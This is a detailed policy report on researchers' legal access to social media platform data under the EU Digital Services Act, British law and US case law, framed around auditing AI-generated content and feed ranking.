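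Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work. Most rejections used a template with no room for specific reasons, and X didn't monitor replies. The application form asked for details of board members and "indirect" sources of funding, and two researchers told the Commission they feared X was mapping who paid for research in the field. X had recently sued several of its critics in civil society.

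Successful applicants received the $5,000 tier free for about six months. It allowed a tenth as many posts as Twitter's academic program had allowed, and X hadn't told applicants about the limit in advance.

### What the Commission ruled

The Commission upheld its objections to X's eligibility rules, review process, data quotas and ban on scraping. It dropped only the complaint about the length of access, according to Marsh and Seiling.

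Much of the dispute was about the word "solely". X argued that the data had to contribute "directly and exclusively" to understanding systemic risks in the EU. It asked one successful applicant three times to confirm that a project was about misinformation in elections rather than misinformation in general. The Commission interprets "solely" as limiting what researchers use the data for, not how much they collect or how widely they look. Researchers can therefore collect posts about elections around the world if the comparison helps them understand a risk to European elections.

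Under X's reading, a team studying AI videos of fake doctors might have been able to request only health videos. Under the Commission's reading, the team could probably justify requesting a broad sample of videos, since it would need one to work out how common the fake doctors are. A study of harmless AI cartoons would still have trouble qualifying under the Commission's reading.

The Commission went further on scraping. X's terms of service banned automated data collection without the company's written consent. The Commission found such a ban "in direct contradiction" with Article 40(12) and ordered X to stop imposing it on qualified researchers. It argued that researchers need to collect data independently to test how a user's actions change the feed, which they can't do through X's API, and to check whether the API's data is accurate. The ban had also made university ethics boards reluctant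 to approve projects.

Marsh and Seiling add that researchers don't have to ask permission first, because waiting for an answer could itself cause undue delay. But X can still detect and block a scraper. The researchers would then have to prove that they qualify and ask X to unblock their computers, which could take weeks during an election.

### X's defense and its appeal

X told the Commission that Article 40 was too unclear to enforce because the Commission hadn't yet adopted the detailed rules the DSA calls for. It also said that people might pose as researchers to collect data for businesses or hostile governments, and that even public posts can reveal sensitive information. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X was selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. This strongly answers the confidentiality argument, but researchers would still need to protect personal data.

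X also objected that the Commission had analyzed only four rejections in depth and had chosen them because they looked particularly flawed. This is a fair criticism of the four cases as a sample, but the finding that X approved nobody for almost five months doesn't depend on them.

X argued that bulk scraping strains its servers, invites spam and fake accounts, and reduces its API revenue. It said that a duty to allow scraping would interfere with its property rights and its freedom to run its business, and that no researcher had asked for permission to scrape. Heavy scraping can be costly for a platform, but the Commission's order covers only qualified researchers, not the "indiscriminate" scraping that X described.

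X.AI Holdings, a parent company of X, challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. The Commission had addressed the decision to it, two other companies in the group and Elon Musk personally. EUR-Lex's official notice, *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight pleas in case T-120/26. In three, the company disputes that it can be held liable as a provider of X, and in another it alleges that the Commission violated its rights of defense. In the seventh, it argues that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and imposed duties on the scope and manner of access that the article doesn't contain.

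The seventh plea has some basis in the text, because Article 40(12) mentions neither fees nor scraping. The Commission relied partly on recital 98, which is not binding and says that platforms "should not prevent" qualifying researchers from using public data. But a right to prompt access to public data would be worth little if a platform could charge $5,000 a month for its API and forbid every other way of collecting it.

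If X.AI Holdings won only on liability, the court might not have to decide what Article 40(12) means, but a win on the seventh plea could weaken researchers' rights on every very large platform. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to intervene, according to *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

### The charge of censorship

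The public can read the decision because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained it by subpoena and posted it on X in January 2026, calling it the EU's "secret censorship decision". On 3 February, the committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). In a statement that day, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the committee said the Commission had pressured platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings to change their worldwide moderation rules. House Republicans also accuse the Commission of targeting X for permitting open debate, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026).

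Marsh and Seiling object that the committee wrongly described the researcher data as "coveted" internal data, when it was public and X already sold it. *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that the decision sets out X's arguments on each violation and the Commission's assessment of them.

None of the three violations concerned posts that X had left up or taken down, so the decision is poor evidence of censorship. The committee's wider claim about the closed-door meetings rests on other documents, so the decision can't settle it. The complaint about secrecy has more merit. Fabbri, who otherwise finds the decision well founded, also thinks the Commission should explain why it keeps its enforcement records confidential. Marsh and Seiling note that the Commission has to publish a version of the decision anyway.

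### The action plan

X had 90 working days to propose remedies for researcher access (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Its first proposals were inadequate. On 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services judged a later plan only partly adequate and criticized its audit measures in particular. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

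Under the plan, X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and change its terms so they no longer forbid these researchers from scraping public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes. X must then submit an independent audit and carry out any recommendations in it.

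Samuel suspects that X made these promises mainly to avoid daily penalties. Seiling's research group runs a tracker to which researchers submit their correspondence with platforms, and it contained no case in which X had granted direct access. The tracker probably understates X's approvals somewhat, since people may be more likely to report rejections and the Commission counted 12 approvals.

Bekavac and Palmieri point to gaps in X's plan. X promised "appropriate volumes" of data without saying how much that is, and it promised to remove only the contractual ban on scraping, so it could still block researchers by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri want the audit to compare the API's data with what users see, because an auditor who checked only that a form and a fee waiver existed could approve a system that returned very little data.

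### Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It said the companies' procedures were burdensome and their tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta denies breaching the DSA (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*). TikTok argues that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law and wants regulators to explain how to comply with both that law and the DSA (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). The Commission doesn't appear to have reached a final decision in either case.

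In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured how much data is missing from Instagram's and TikTok's research tools. They ran one sock-puppet account on Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 posts. When they searched for the same posts with those tools, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

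The Instagram figure is out of date. It reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts the sock puppet saw. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would have excluded only 2.5%. The change gives researchers better access to AI slop, since new accounts can reach large audiences through recommendations before they have many followers.

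TikTok's tool also leaves out videos by users under 18, and neither company's tool covers live streams or Instagram Stories. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available, including some that had been played more than a million times. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. TikTok requires researchers to refresh data collected through its tool at least every 30 days and delete anything the tool no longer returns.

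These percentages come from one account on each platform. Both accounts followed politics, so an account with other interests might have lost more or fewer posts.

### What public data reveals about AI-generated content

Public data includes posts, any visible labels and view counts. With a random sample of public posts, researchers could estimate the AI-generated share of uploads, which Kapwing's counts of slop in feeds don't include. If AI-generated posts made up 20% of uploads and received 25% of views, their amplification relative to their share of uploads would be 25/20 − 1, or +25%.

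X's quota of 1 million posts a month would be more than enough for this. If the posts were a random sample and researchers classified them all correctly, the margin of error on the 20% would be less than 0.1 percentage points. Classifying the posts would be much harder than collecting enough of them.

Platforms' own AI labels could help, but the research tools may not include them. Bekavac and Mayer found fields that appear to record AI detection in the data that platforms sent to the browser, but not in the data that the research tools returned. They inferred what the fields mean from their names, because the companies don't document them. If the labels are still missing, researchers would have to scrape them from the platform, so for this purpose the ruling on scraping may be more useful than free access to an API.

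Deleted posts could bias the estimate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 uploads are AI-generated, and 35% of those and 20% of the others disappear before researchers collect them. The sample would contain 130 AI-generated posts and 640 others, so the AI-generated share would appear to be 17% instead of 20%. View counts can also be out of date. TikTok warns that those in its research tool may lag by up to ten days, which is long enough to miss most of a video's growth in views.

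Even perfect public data couldn't show who saw a post or why. A count of a million views on a video doesn't show how many viewers were children, or how many views came from the ranked feed rather than from searches or links sent by friends. The +25% in the example could therefore come from ranking, the accounts' existing followers or people sharing the videos. Public pages also don't show the ranking model's scores for a post, or whether staff boosted it.

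Researchers can scrape the feeds of their own test accounts to see what the platform recommends, and the Commission's reasoning supports this. But a platform might still try to enforce a separate rule against fake accounts. Test accounts also can't show what millions of real users saw. To learn that, researchers need the platform's exposure logs, which are non-public data covered by Article 40(4).

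## Non-public data: vetted researchers

Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator for exposure logs or other non-public data under Article 40(4). If the coordinator approves the project, it instructs the platform to share the data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, usually called the delegated act, contains the detailed rules. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October 2025.

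Twitter and Meta decided whether the 2020 experiments could go ahead, whereas under Article 40(4) the regulator decides and the company can ask for changes on only two grounds. But by mid-September 2026, coordinators had not approved any applications.

### The seven conditions

Article 40(8) lists what applicants must show. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the media regulator that serves as Ireland's coordinator, sets out seven conditions. Researchers must show that they

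1. belong to a research organization;
2. are independent of commercial interests;
3. have disclosed who funds the research;
4. can meet the security, confidentiality and data protection requirements that the data calls for;
5. need the data, for the period requested, and are asking for no more than the research requires;
6. will use it to study systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do to reduce them;
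7. will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Researchers requesting public data under Article 40(12) don't have to meet the first and last conditions. Disclosing a commercial interest isn't enough to satisfy the second.

The sixth condition gives the coordinator a lot of discretion. Van de Kerkhof (2025) points out in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that access depends on how one national regulator interprets systemic risk. A study of deepfakes in an election would clearly qualify. A study of harmless AI cartoons is as hard to justify here as under the public-data rules, although the Commission's "rabbit hole" case against TikTok should help applicants.

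### From application to data

Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. They can send the application to the coordinator in their organization's home country or to the one in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision in either case, and the one in the organization's country gives only a preliminary opinion. Researchers outside the EU can also apply.

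Coimisiún na Meán will decide most applications because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, including TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. To spread the work, it encourages researchers in other EU countries to apply to their own national regulator first. Each application covers one platform, so a team comparing AI videos on TikTok and Instagram would have to apply twice.

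If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, how the platform must provide it, and the start and end dates for access. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal.

The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If the platform says it lacks the data, it must explain why, for example because the data doesn't exist or because encryption blocks access. If it objects on security or confidentiality grounds, the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access would reduce it.

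The delegated act's recitals add that commercial considerations can affect how researchers get access but don't automatically justify refusing it. If TikTok argued that a test result would reveal its product plans, the coordinator could have researchers sign a confidentiality agreement and view the result on a secure system.

A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and if it and the platform don't agree, the coordinator's decision stands. The researchers have no right to join, but the coordinator may invite them.

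| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the platform is established | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
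| Finish mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

Van de Kerkhof puts the maximum at 150 working days, but this leaves out the steps before mediation. With those, the process could take nearly eight months, even without extensions. Either side can also go to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by an Irish law firm, says that a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law, which sets tight deadlines.

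The coordinator decides how researchers get the data. For less sensitive data, the platform might send files or provide an interface that the researchers' software can query. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled system where researchers can analyze data but not take it away. The platform or a third party can run this environment. The operator must give each researcher their own login, provide enough computing power for the project and keep logs of what researchers do. If the platform is the operator, it could probably learn from those logs which analyses the researchers are running.

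The platform can't impose rules on storing, refreshing or deleting the data that aren't in the reasoned request. So if the request allowed a vetted team to store records of AI videos, the team could keep them after TikTok removed the videos, unlike users of TikTok's research tool for public data.

### What counts as data

The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request. Several would help in auditing a feed, including individual histories of what people saw and how they responded, the data platforms use to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different groups of users. Twitter's holdout group was a long-running test of this kind, and a vetted researcher could ask TikTok for the results from its reported control group.

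The examples don't include source code or the prompts that tell a language model how to label posts, but the list isn't exhaustive. Coimisiún na Meán's guide says researchers who meet the conditions can request any type of data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) counts internal documentation as non-public data that researchers can seek. Van de Kerkhof is less sure that the right covers internal policy documents or inferred data (conclusions a platform draws about users or posts).

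Inferred data matters for AI-generated content because a slop score and a classifier's judgment that AI made a video are both inferences. The delegated act seems to favor including inferred data, since much of the data platforms use to personalize feeds is inferences about what people like.

Researchers may have a stronger claim to prompts than to source code. Along with the data, platforms must give researchers whatever they need to understand it, such as codebooks. If X shared Grok's slop scores, the prompt that defines slop would be the closest thing to a codebook. X could object that spammers would exploit a leaked prompt, but it would then have to notify the coordinator of the risk and, where possible, offer other information instead. The duty to provide explanatory material also covers documents about a system's architecture, but a platform could probably meet it without handing over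 any code.

Platforms have argued for narrower definitions of "data". Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the term. The ten submissions Annabell analyzed from the Commission's consultation on the draft act covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. If a coordinator accepted both arguments, researchers would get almost no data.

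Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data, for instance by building new logging systems. This argument has more support in the final text, which accepts that a platform can't share data that doesn't exist. A platform that had never tried to identify AI-generated posts could truthfully say it had no figures on them. But it would still have records of what people saw, and researchers could request those and classify the posts themselves.

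Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company holds. Van de Kerkhof calls this the "data standoff". Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they have, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and tools, while TikTok favored numerical metrics. The retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests. If a platform claims not to have data that its catalogue omits, the coordinator will find it hard to check.

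X's published code helps researchers somewhat here, because X couldn't easily deny that Grok's slop scores exist. Researchers have no equivalent source for TikTok or Instagram.

### Personal data

A record of everything someone watched can reveal their health, politics or sexuality even without their name. Platforms have cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a reason to be careful, as TikTok did in the dispute over public data. The delegated act largely resolves that objection for non-public data. Its recitals state that Article 40(4) places a legal obligation on the platform, and the GDPR allows companies to process personal data to meet one.

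Researchers need a separate legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. They must also show that they have considered the risks to the people in the data, for example with a data protection impact assessment. Data without names still falls under the GDPR if someone could link it to individuals. The fifth condition also limits how much personal data researchers can request. A team that could answer its question with daily totals would struggle to justify asking for individual viewing histories.

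Van de Kerkhof sees a gap in the safeguards. The draft delegated act required coordinators to ask data protection authorities for advice, but the final version only allows them to. Universities anywhere in the world can apply, and van de Kerkhof worries that a government, such as Russia's, could pressure a university to hand over Europeans' data. The recitals mention security risks to the EU as a possible reason for delaying a decision, but don't specify how much weight to give those risks.

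The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, could have settled some of these questions in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), whose final version it adopted on 17 September 2026. The guidelines have chapters on content moderation, advertising, recommender systems, minors and risk assessments, but none on researchers' access to data. The most relevant part is general advice that coordinators and data protection authorities should consult each other when a case involves the law that the other enforces. This could lead to some of the consultation that the delegated act made optional, but researchers still have to rely on the delegated act for specific rules.

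### The record so far

Before the new right took effect, researchers were already keen to use it. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) covered 116 researchers from March to May 2025, and 89% expected to apply. Those who planned to apply within a year expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. Of all respondents, 55% wanted data on platforms' systems or governance, and 57% wanted anonymous data on individual users. The survey spread through research networks, so it probably reached the most interested people, and the regulator treats its figures as indicative.

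Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about 11% of the number that the survey's respondents alone had planned for the first six months. Most were for data from social media platforms, and the main topics were the spread of illegal content, advertising transparency and "AI features".

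The Commission didn't explain what "AI features" means. It could refer to chatbots inside the platforms, AI-generated posts or AI models that rank the feed. The public can't check which, because coordinators publish an overview of a project only after they approve it, and the topics of refused and pending applications stay private unless the researchers disclose them.

One team did disclose that its application was refused. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study how paid political content had spread on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool had failed to return, as well as non-public data such as reported content, reshares tracked outside the platform and the company's internal enforcement guidelines.

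The applicants applied through the Dutch coordinator because they worked at Dutch universities. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán refused the application because it found that they had not met five of the seven conditions. According to the regulator, they hadn't proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, given enough evidence of commercial independence or data security, justified the data and periods they requested, or explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

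Some of these failures were about paperwork. The team worked full-time at two universities but couldn't prove it, because the documents weren't in a language that the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says it assesses applications only in English or Irish. The team had also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for preparing the application like a bid for research funding, when it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court.

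In Ireland, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review under the *Broadcasting Act 2009*. The regulator can withdraw access from a researcher who no longer meets the conditions.

Coordinators hadn't approved any applications by mid-September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said coordinators reviewed applications very closely and asked researchers several rounds of questions before considering approval. Platforms have to share non-public data under Article 40(4) only after a coordinator approves a request, so no researcher could have received such data through this route by then.

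Even an application filed on the day of the May roundtable would have reached the 80-day limit by about 10 September. All 49 applications should therefore have had a decision or a notice of delay before Weller spoke. No public source gives the number of refusals, so it isn't clear how many applications were refused and how many were late.

Regulators have some reason to move slowly at first. Matheson expects court cases to develop quickly, and a platform would probably challenge an early approval if the regulator had overlooked a condition. But there have been fewer applications than expected, so the number of requests can't explain the delay. Seiling and colleagues had warned that Ireland could become a bottleneck and called on governments to fund the coordinators properly.

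From the end of December 2026, researchers should also be able to request data from ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

### Who is left out

Journalists can become vetted researchers only if they belong to a research organization. Civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission, so a non-profit such as AI Forensics might be eligible. The company Kapwing and the journalists at Indicator almost certainly wouldn't be, even though they produced some of the best-known figures on AI slop and labels. They would have to rely on public data and their own tests.

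The main argument for these limits is that the data is unusually sensitive. An institution can provide security staff, legal advice and ethics reviews, and the coordinator can hold it to its commitments. The ban on commercial interests also makes it harder for a company to use the scheme to learn a competitor's secrets. Despite their refusal, Goanta and Iamnitchi support strict safeguards because the data could expose some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities.

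Institutional membership is an imperfect safeguard. The Facebook data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica came from an academic at the University of Cambridge. Requirements on how researchers store and use data probably protect people better than institutional membership does. Platforms told the Commission that researchers might handle data carelessly, but Weller noted that the same companies regularly sell data.

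Many researchers who meet the formal conditions don't have the money or facilities to apply. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, only 39% had access to a secure processing environment, and 33% said their organization's lack of infrastructure or legal support could stop them from applying. Using a platform's own secure system would solve part of the problem, but researchers would still need to show they could protect the data.

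Funding was the most common worry (58%), and 43% feared legal, personal or safety consequences from studying the platforms. Only 16% had full funding for their planned projects, and 20% said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. The delegated act lets researchers apply while a funding decision is pending, but a researcher on a two-year grant could still spend a third of it waiting for access.

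Goanta and Iamnitchi came to see their application as an institutional one "with a researcher's face". They recommend involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Teams that span several universities may also need contracts on security standards and on who is liable if data leaks. Large universities can do this more easily than small ones, so the scheme could favor institutions that already have the best resources.

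Researchers who get access can use the data only for the approved project, and anyone who joins the team later needs a new application. The team also can't show the data to journal reviewers. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. Without them, another team could check a finding only by applying for the same data, which the platform might no longer have.

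## Access in Britain and the United States

Researchers in Britain and the United States have no legal right to platform data comparable to the one in Article 40. They can apply for data under it, but only to study risks in the EU. A British team could request public posts on X to study deepfakes in a German election, but not in a British one. For research at home, British and American researchers depend on data that companies offer, volunteers share or they collect themselves.

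### The end of the voluntary tools

For years, companies offered more data access than the law required. Twitter closed its free research interface (API) in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and newsrooms used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*, calls the result a "post-API" environment.

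*Can we fix access to platform data* points out that the old tools covered only part of the public data and never showed deleted posts, the reasons for deletion or companies' internal policies. Neither tool recorded what individual users saw, so neither could have measured amplification. But they could show which posts were going viral in real time.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which is open to academics and non-profit researchers who apply, but not to most newsrooms. X mainly sells access, and TikTok has its own research tool. *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, argues that such tools return partial data and that companies can revoke access with little notice.

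An auditor of AI-generated content would also want to filter posts by AI label, but the Meta and TikTok tools that Bekavac and Mayer tested didn't appear to return the labels. Researchers could search captions for phrases such as "made with AI", but this search would miss the automatic labels that make up most of TikTok's recent total.

The problem extends beyond these three companies. *The Data Not Found Report*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, compared access to public posts and advertising data on 15 platforms in the EU, Britain and Brazil. In its *Recommendations*, NetLab UFRJ concludes that meaningful transparency "remains the exception rather than the norm."

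### Britain's unused power

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand information from platforms, but it gave researchers no such right. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 20 August 2025, added section 154A to the 2023 act. Under the new section, the Secretary of State may, but need not, make regulations requiring platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety.

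The regulations could let researchers apply for data and let Ofcom, or a new body, send platforms "researcher access notices". They could also require researchers and platforms to pay fees, and create powers to inspect companies and fine them.

In some ways, the British power is broader than the EU's. The act defines independent research as any research not done on behalf of a regulated service, so researchers don't have to belong to a research organization. Indicator's journalists, and perhaps even the company Kapwing, could qualify unless the regulations excluded them. The act also doesn't stop regulations from requiring platforms to disclose trade secrets. It rules out only disclosures that would break data protection law or legal privilege, and the duty to hand over data counts in deciding whether a disclosure breaks data protection law. That should make it harder for a platform to cite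 privacy law as a reason to withhold everything.

The government could still narrow this access by limiting the regulations to certain researchers, platforms, topics or kinds of data. Harmless AI slop might fall outside "online safety matters", as it may fall outside systemic risk in the EU.

The government has not yet used this power. It must first consult Ofcom, the data protection regulator, and representatives of platforms and researchers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first regulations. On 30 March 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that no consultation had been published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). In September, Boutopoulou described the consultation as "forthcoming".

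The delay comes despite advice from Ofcom. Its *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, which the government laid before Parliament in July 2025, set out three options: clarify the existing law, impose new duties on platforms with a regulator as backstop, or set up an independent intermediary to manage access.

### What the Taskforce recommends

Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded program, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce in 2025 to work out what British researchers need. In June 2026, the Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* reported "little visible progress" since Ofcom's report. Katharine Dommett of the University of Sheffield, a co-chair of the Taskforce, wrote that researchers can't answer basic questions about election campaigns, including whether material is authentic or a deepfake.

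The taskforce published its final report on 9 September. It recommends developing three access routes together because none meets every need, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The table shows what each route could add to an audit of AI-generated content.

| Route | Recommended change | Possible use in an audit of AI-generated content |
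|---|---|---|
| Scraping of public pages | Clear guidance from regulators, then legal protection written into statute | Counting AI posts, their visible labels and their views |
| Data donation by users | Standard formats first, then continuous sharing | Estimating the AI share of what volunteers saw |
| Independent data intermediary | A statutory body to accredit researchers and manage secure access | Comparing exposure logs from ranked and baseline feeds |

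Only the third route is likely to supply the data needed to measure amplification directly, and it will take the longest to build. Scraping is the quickest to improve because researchers already do it. The interim report calls it a "legal grey area" that exposes universities to lawsuits. The Taskforce also wants a legal defense fund for researchers facing legal action from platforms.

Data donation could start to answer some questions sooner. Megan Wood, who works on the long-running Born in Bradford health study, explains in the interim report that researchers currently ask children how long they spend online each day, which doesn't show what they see. A donated viewing history would show how many AI-generated cartoons a child had watched, though not what the child would have seen under a different ranking.

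The interim report had also recommended that platforms supply complete, well-documented data with consistent definitions. For AI labels, that could mean separate fields for creators' disclosures, watermarks and classifier results, so that researchers could correct for each method's errors.

The Taskforce can't compel anyone to act, and one of its four leaders runs a data donation service that would benefit from its advice. The government doesn't appear to have published a formal response to the final report.

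Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's demands for detailed figures on content moderation, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*. *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks* (Crane, 2026), a notice from a London barristers' chambers, reports that the Divisional Court heard the claims on 5 October and describes the scheme as a "rolling data-gathering regime". Companies that challenge a regulator over moderation figures would probably also challenge notices ordering them to give exposure logs to academics.

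### Scraping and test accounts in American courts

In the United States, researchers' main fear used to be prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and prosecutors could argue that this covered anyone who broke a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination asked a court to reject that reading. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking terms of service alone isn't a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced the threat of prosecution.

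The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database for an improper purpose hadn't violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court left open whether a limit on access must be technical, such as a password, or can be written in a contract.

Researchers can still be sued for breach of contract. The data company hiQ won an early ruling that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the anti-hacking law, but in 2022 a judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. In January 2024, another judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The two cases suggest that logged-out scraping is safer than running test accounts. Logged-out scraping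 can help researchers count posts, but seeing a personalized feed usually requires an account, and opening one means accepting the terms.

X has sued two non-profits that studied it. *Can we fix access to platform data* cites X's 2023 case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which X accused of scraping posts for research. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but he didn't declare scraping lawful. His main objection was that X sought damages for the loss of advertisers who had left after reading CCDH's reports, which made the contract claim an attack on the reports. X appealed the dismissal.

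X's case against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, involves something closer to a sock-puppet audit. In 2023, the group published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas, alleging that Media Matters had produced the pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands and repeatedly refreshing its feed. In August 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case.

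An audit that trained accounts only on AI videos and then reported that the feed was full of slop could face the same accusation. The best protection is to run neutral accounts alongside the trained ones, publish the instructions for both, and avoid presenting the trained accounts as typical users. A company could still sue, and even a weak case can cost a small organization a great deal.

Platforms can also cut off researchers' access without going to court. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw.

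### Bills, free speech and privacy

The main federal proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties first introduced in 2021. That version would have had the National Science Foundation review researchers' proposals, required platforms to supply data for approved projects, and protected researchers from lawsuits if they collected public data responsibly. Congress didn't pass it or the version introduced in 2023, but Boutopoulou says the bill is back before the Senate.

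Any such law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel or restrict companies' speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its main feeds as expressive activity. Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the state was making companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

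Supporters of access can reply that sharing records is different from offering an opinion. American courts give the government more room to require factual disclosures in commerce. A law ordering X to report how much "slop" it showed might conflict with the California ruling, since X would have to say publicly what counts as slop. A law that gave researchers exposure records and let them classify the content themselves would be easier to defend, though courts haven't settled the question.

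Another objection is that governments could use the research to get certain posts removed. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* replies that its work concerns "aggregated platform data" and isn't about monitoring individuals. This is a good answer for a study that needs only daily totals, but a weaker one for viewing histories, which are records of individuals and which an intermediary might eventually handle. Viewing histories would need safeguards, such as removing names, keeping the data on secure systems and barring governments from using it to identify people.

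The industry also objects to the scope of access. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published by Project DISCO, a site run by a technology trade association, warns that "online safety matters" could be very broad and calls the EU's process "fraught". Britain could address the concern about breadth by listing the topics and data covered. The EU's record supports the criticism of its process, though clearer guidance for applicants would help.

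### Action against foreign researchers

In December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. They were Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH; Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index; two leaders of the German group HateAid; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions they opposed. House Republicans had made much the same charge when they released the X decision. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

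Several of the five had campaigned for platforms to remove content or lose advertising, and none was an academic who audits feeds. But CCDH also publishes research on what platforms recommend, and the government didn't clearly distinguish that research from the group's campaigning. A foreign academic who measures how X spreads AI-generated posts might reasonably worry about their next visa application.

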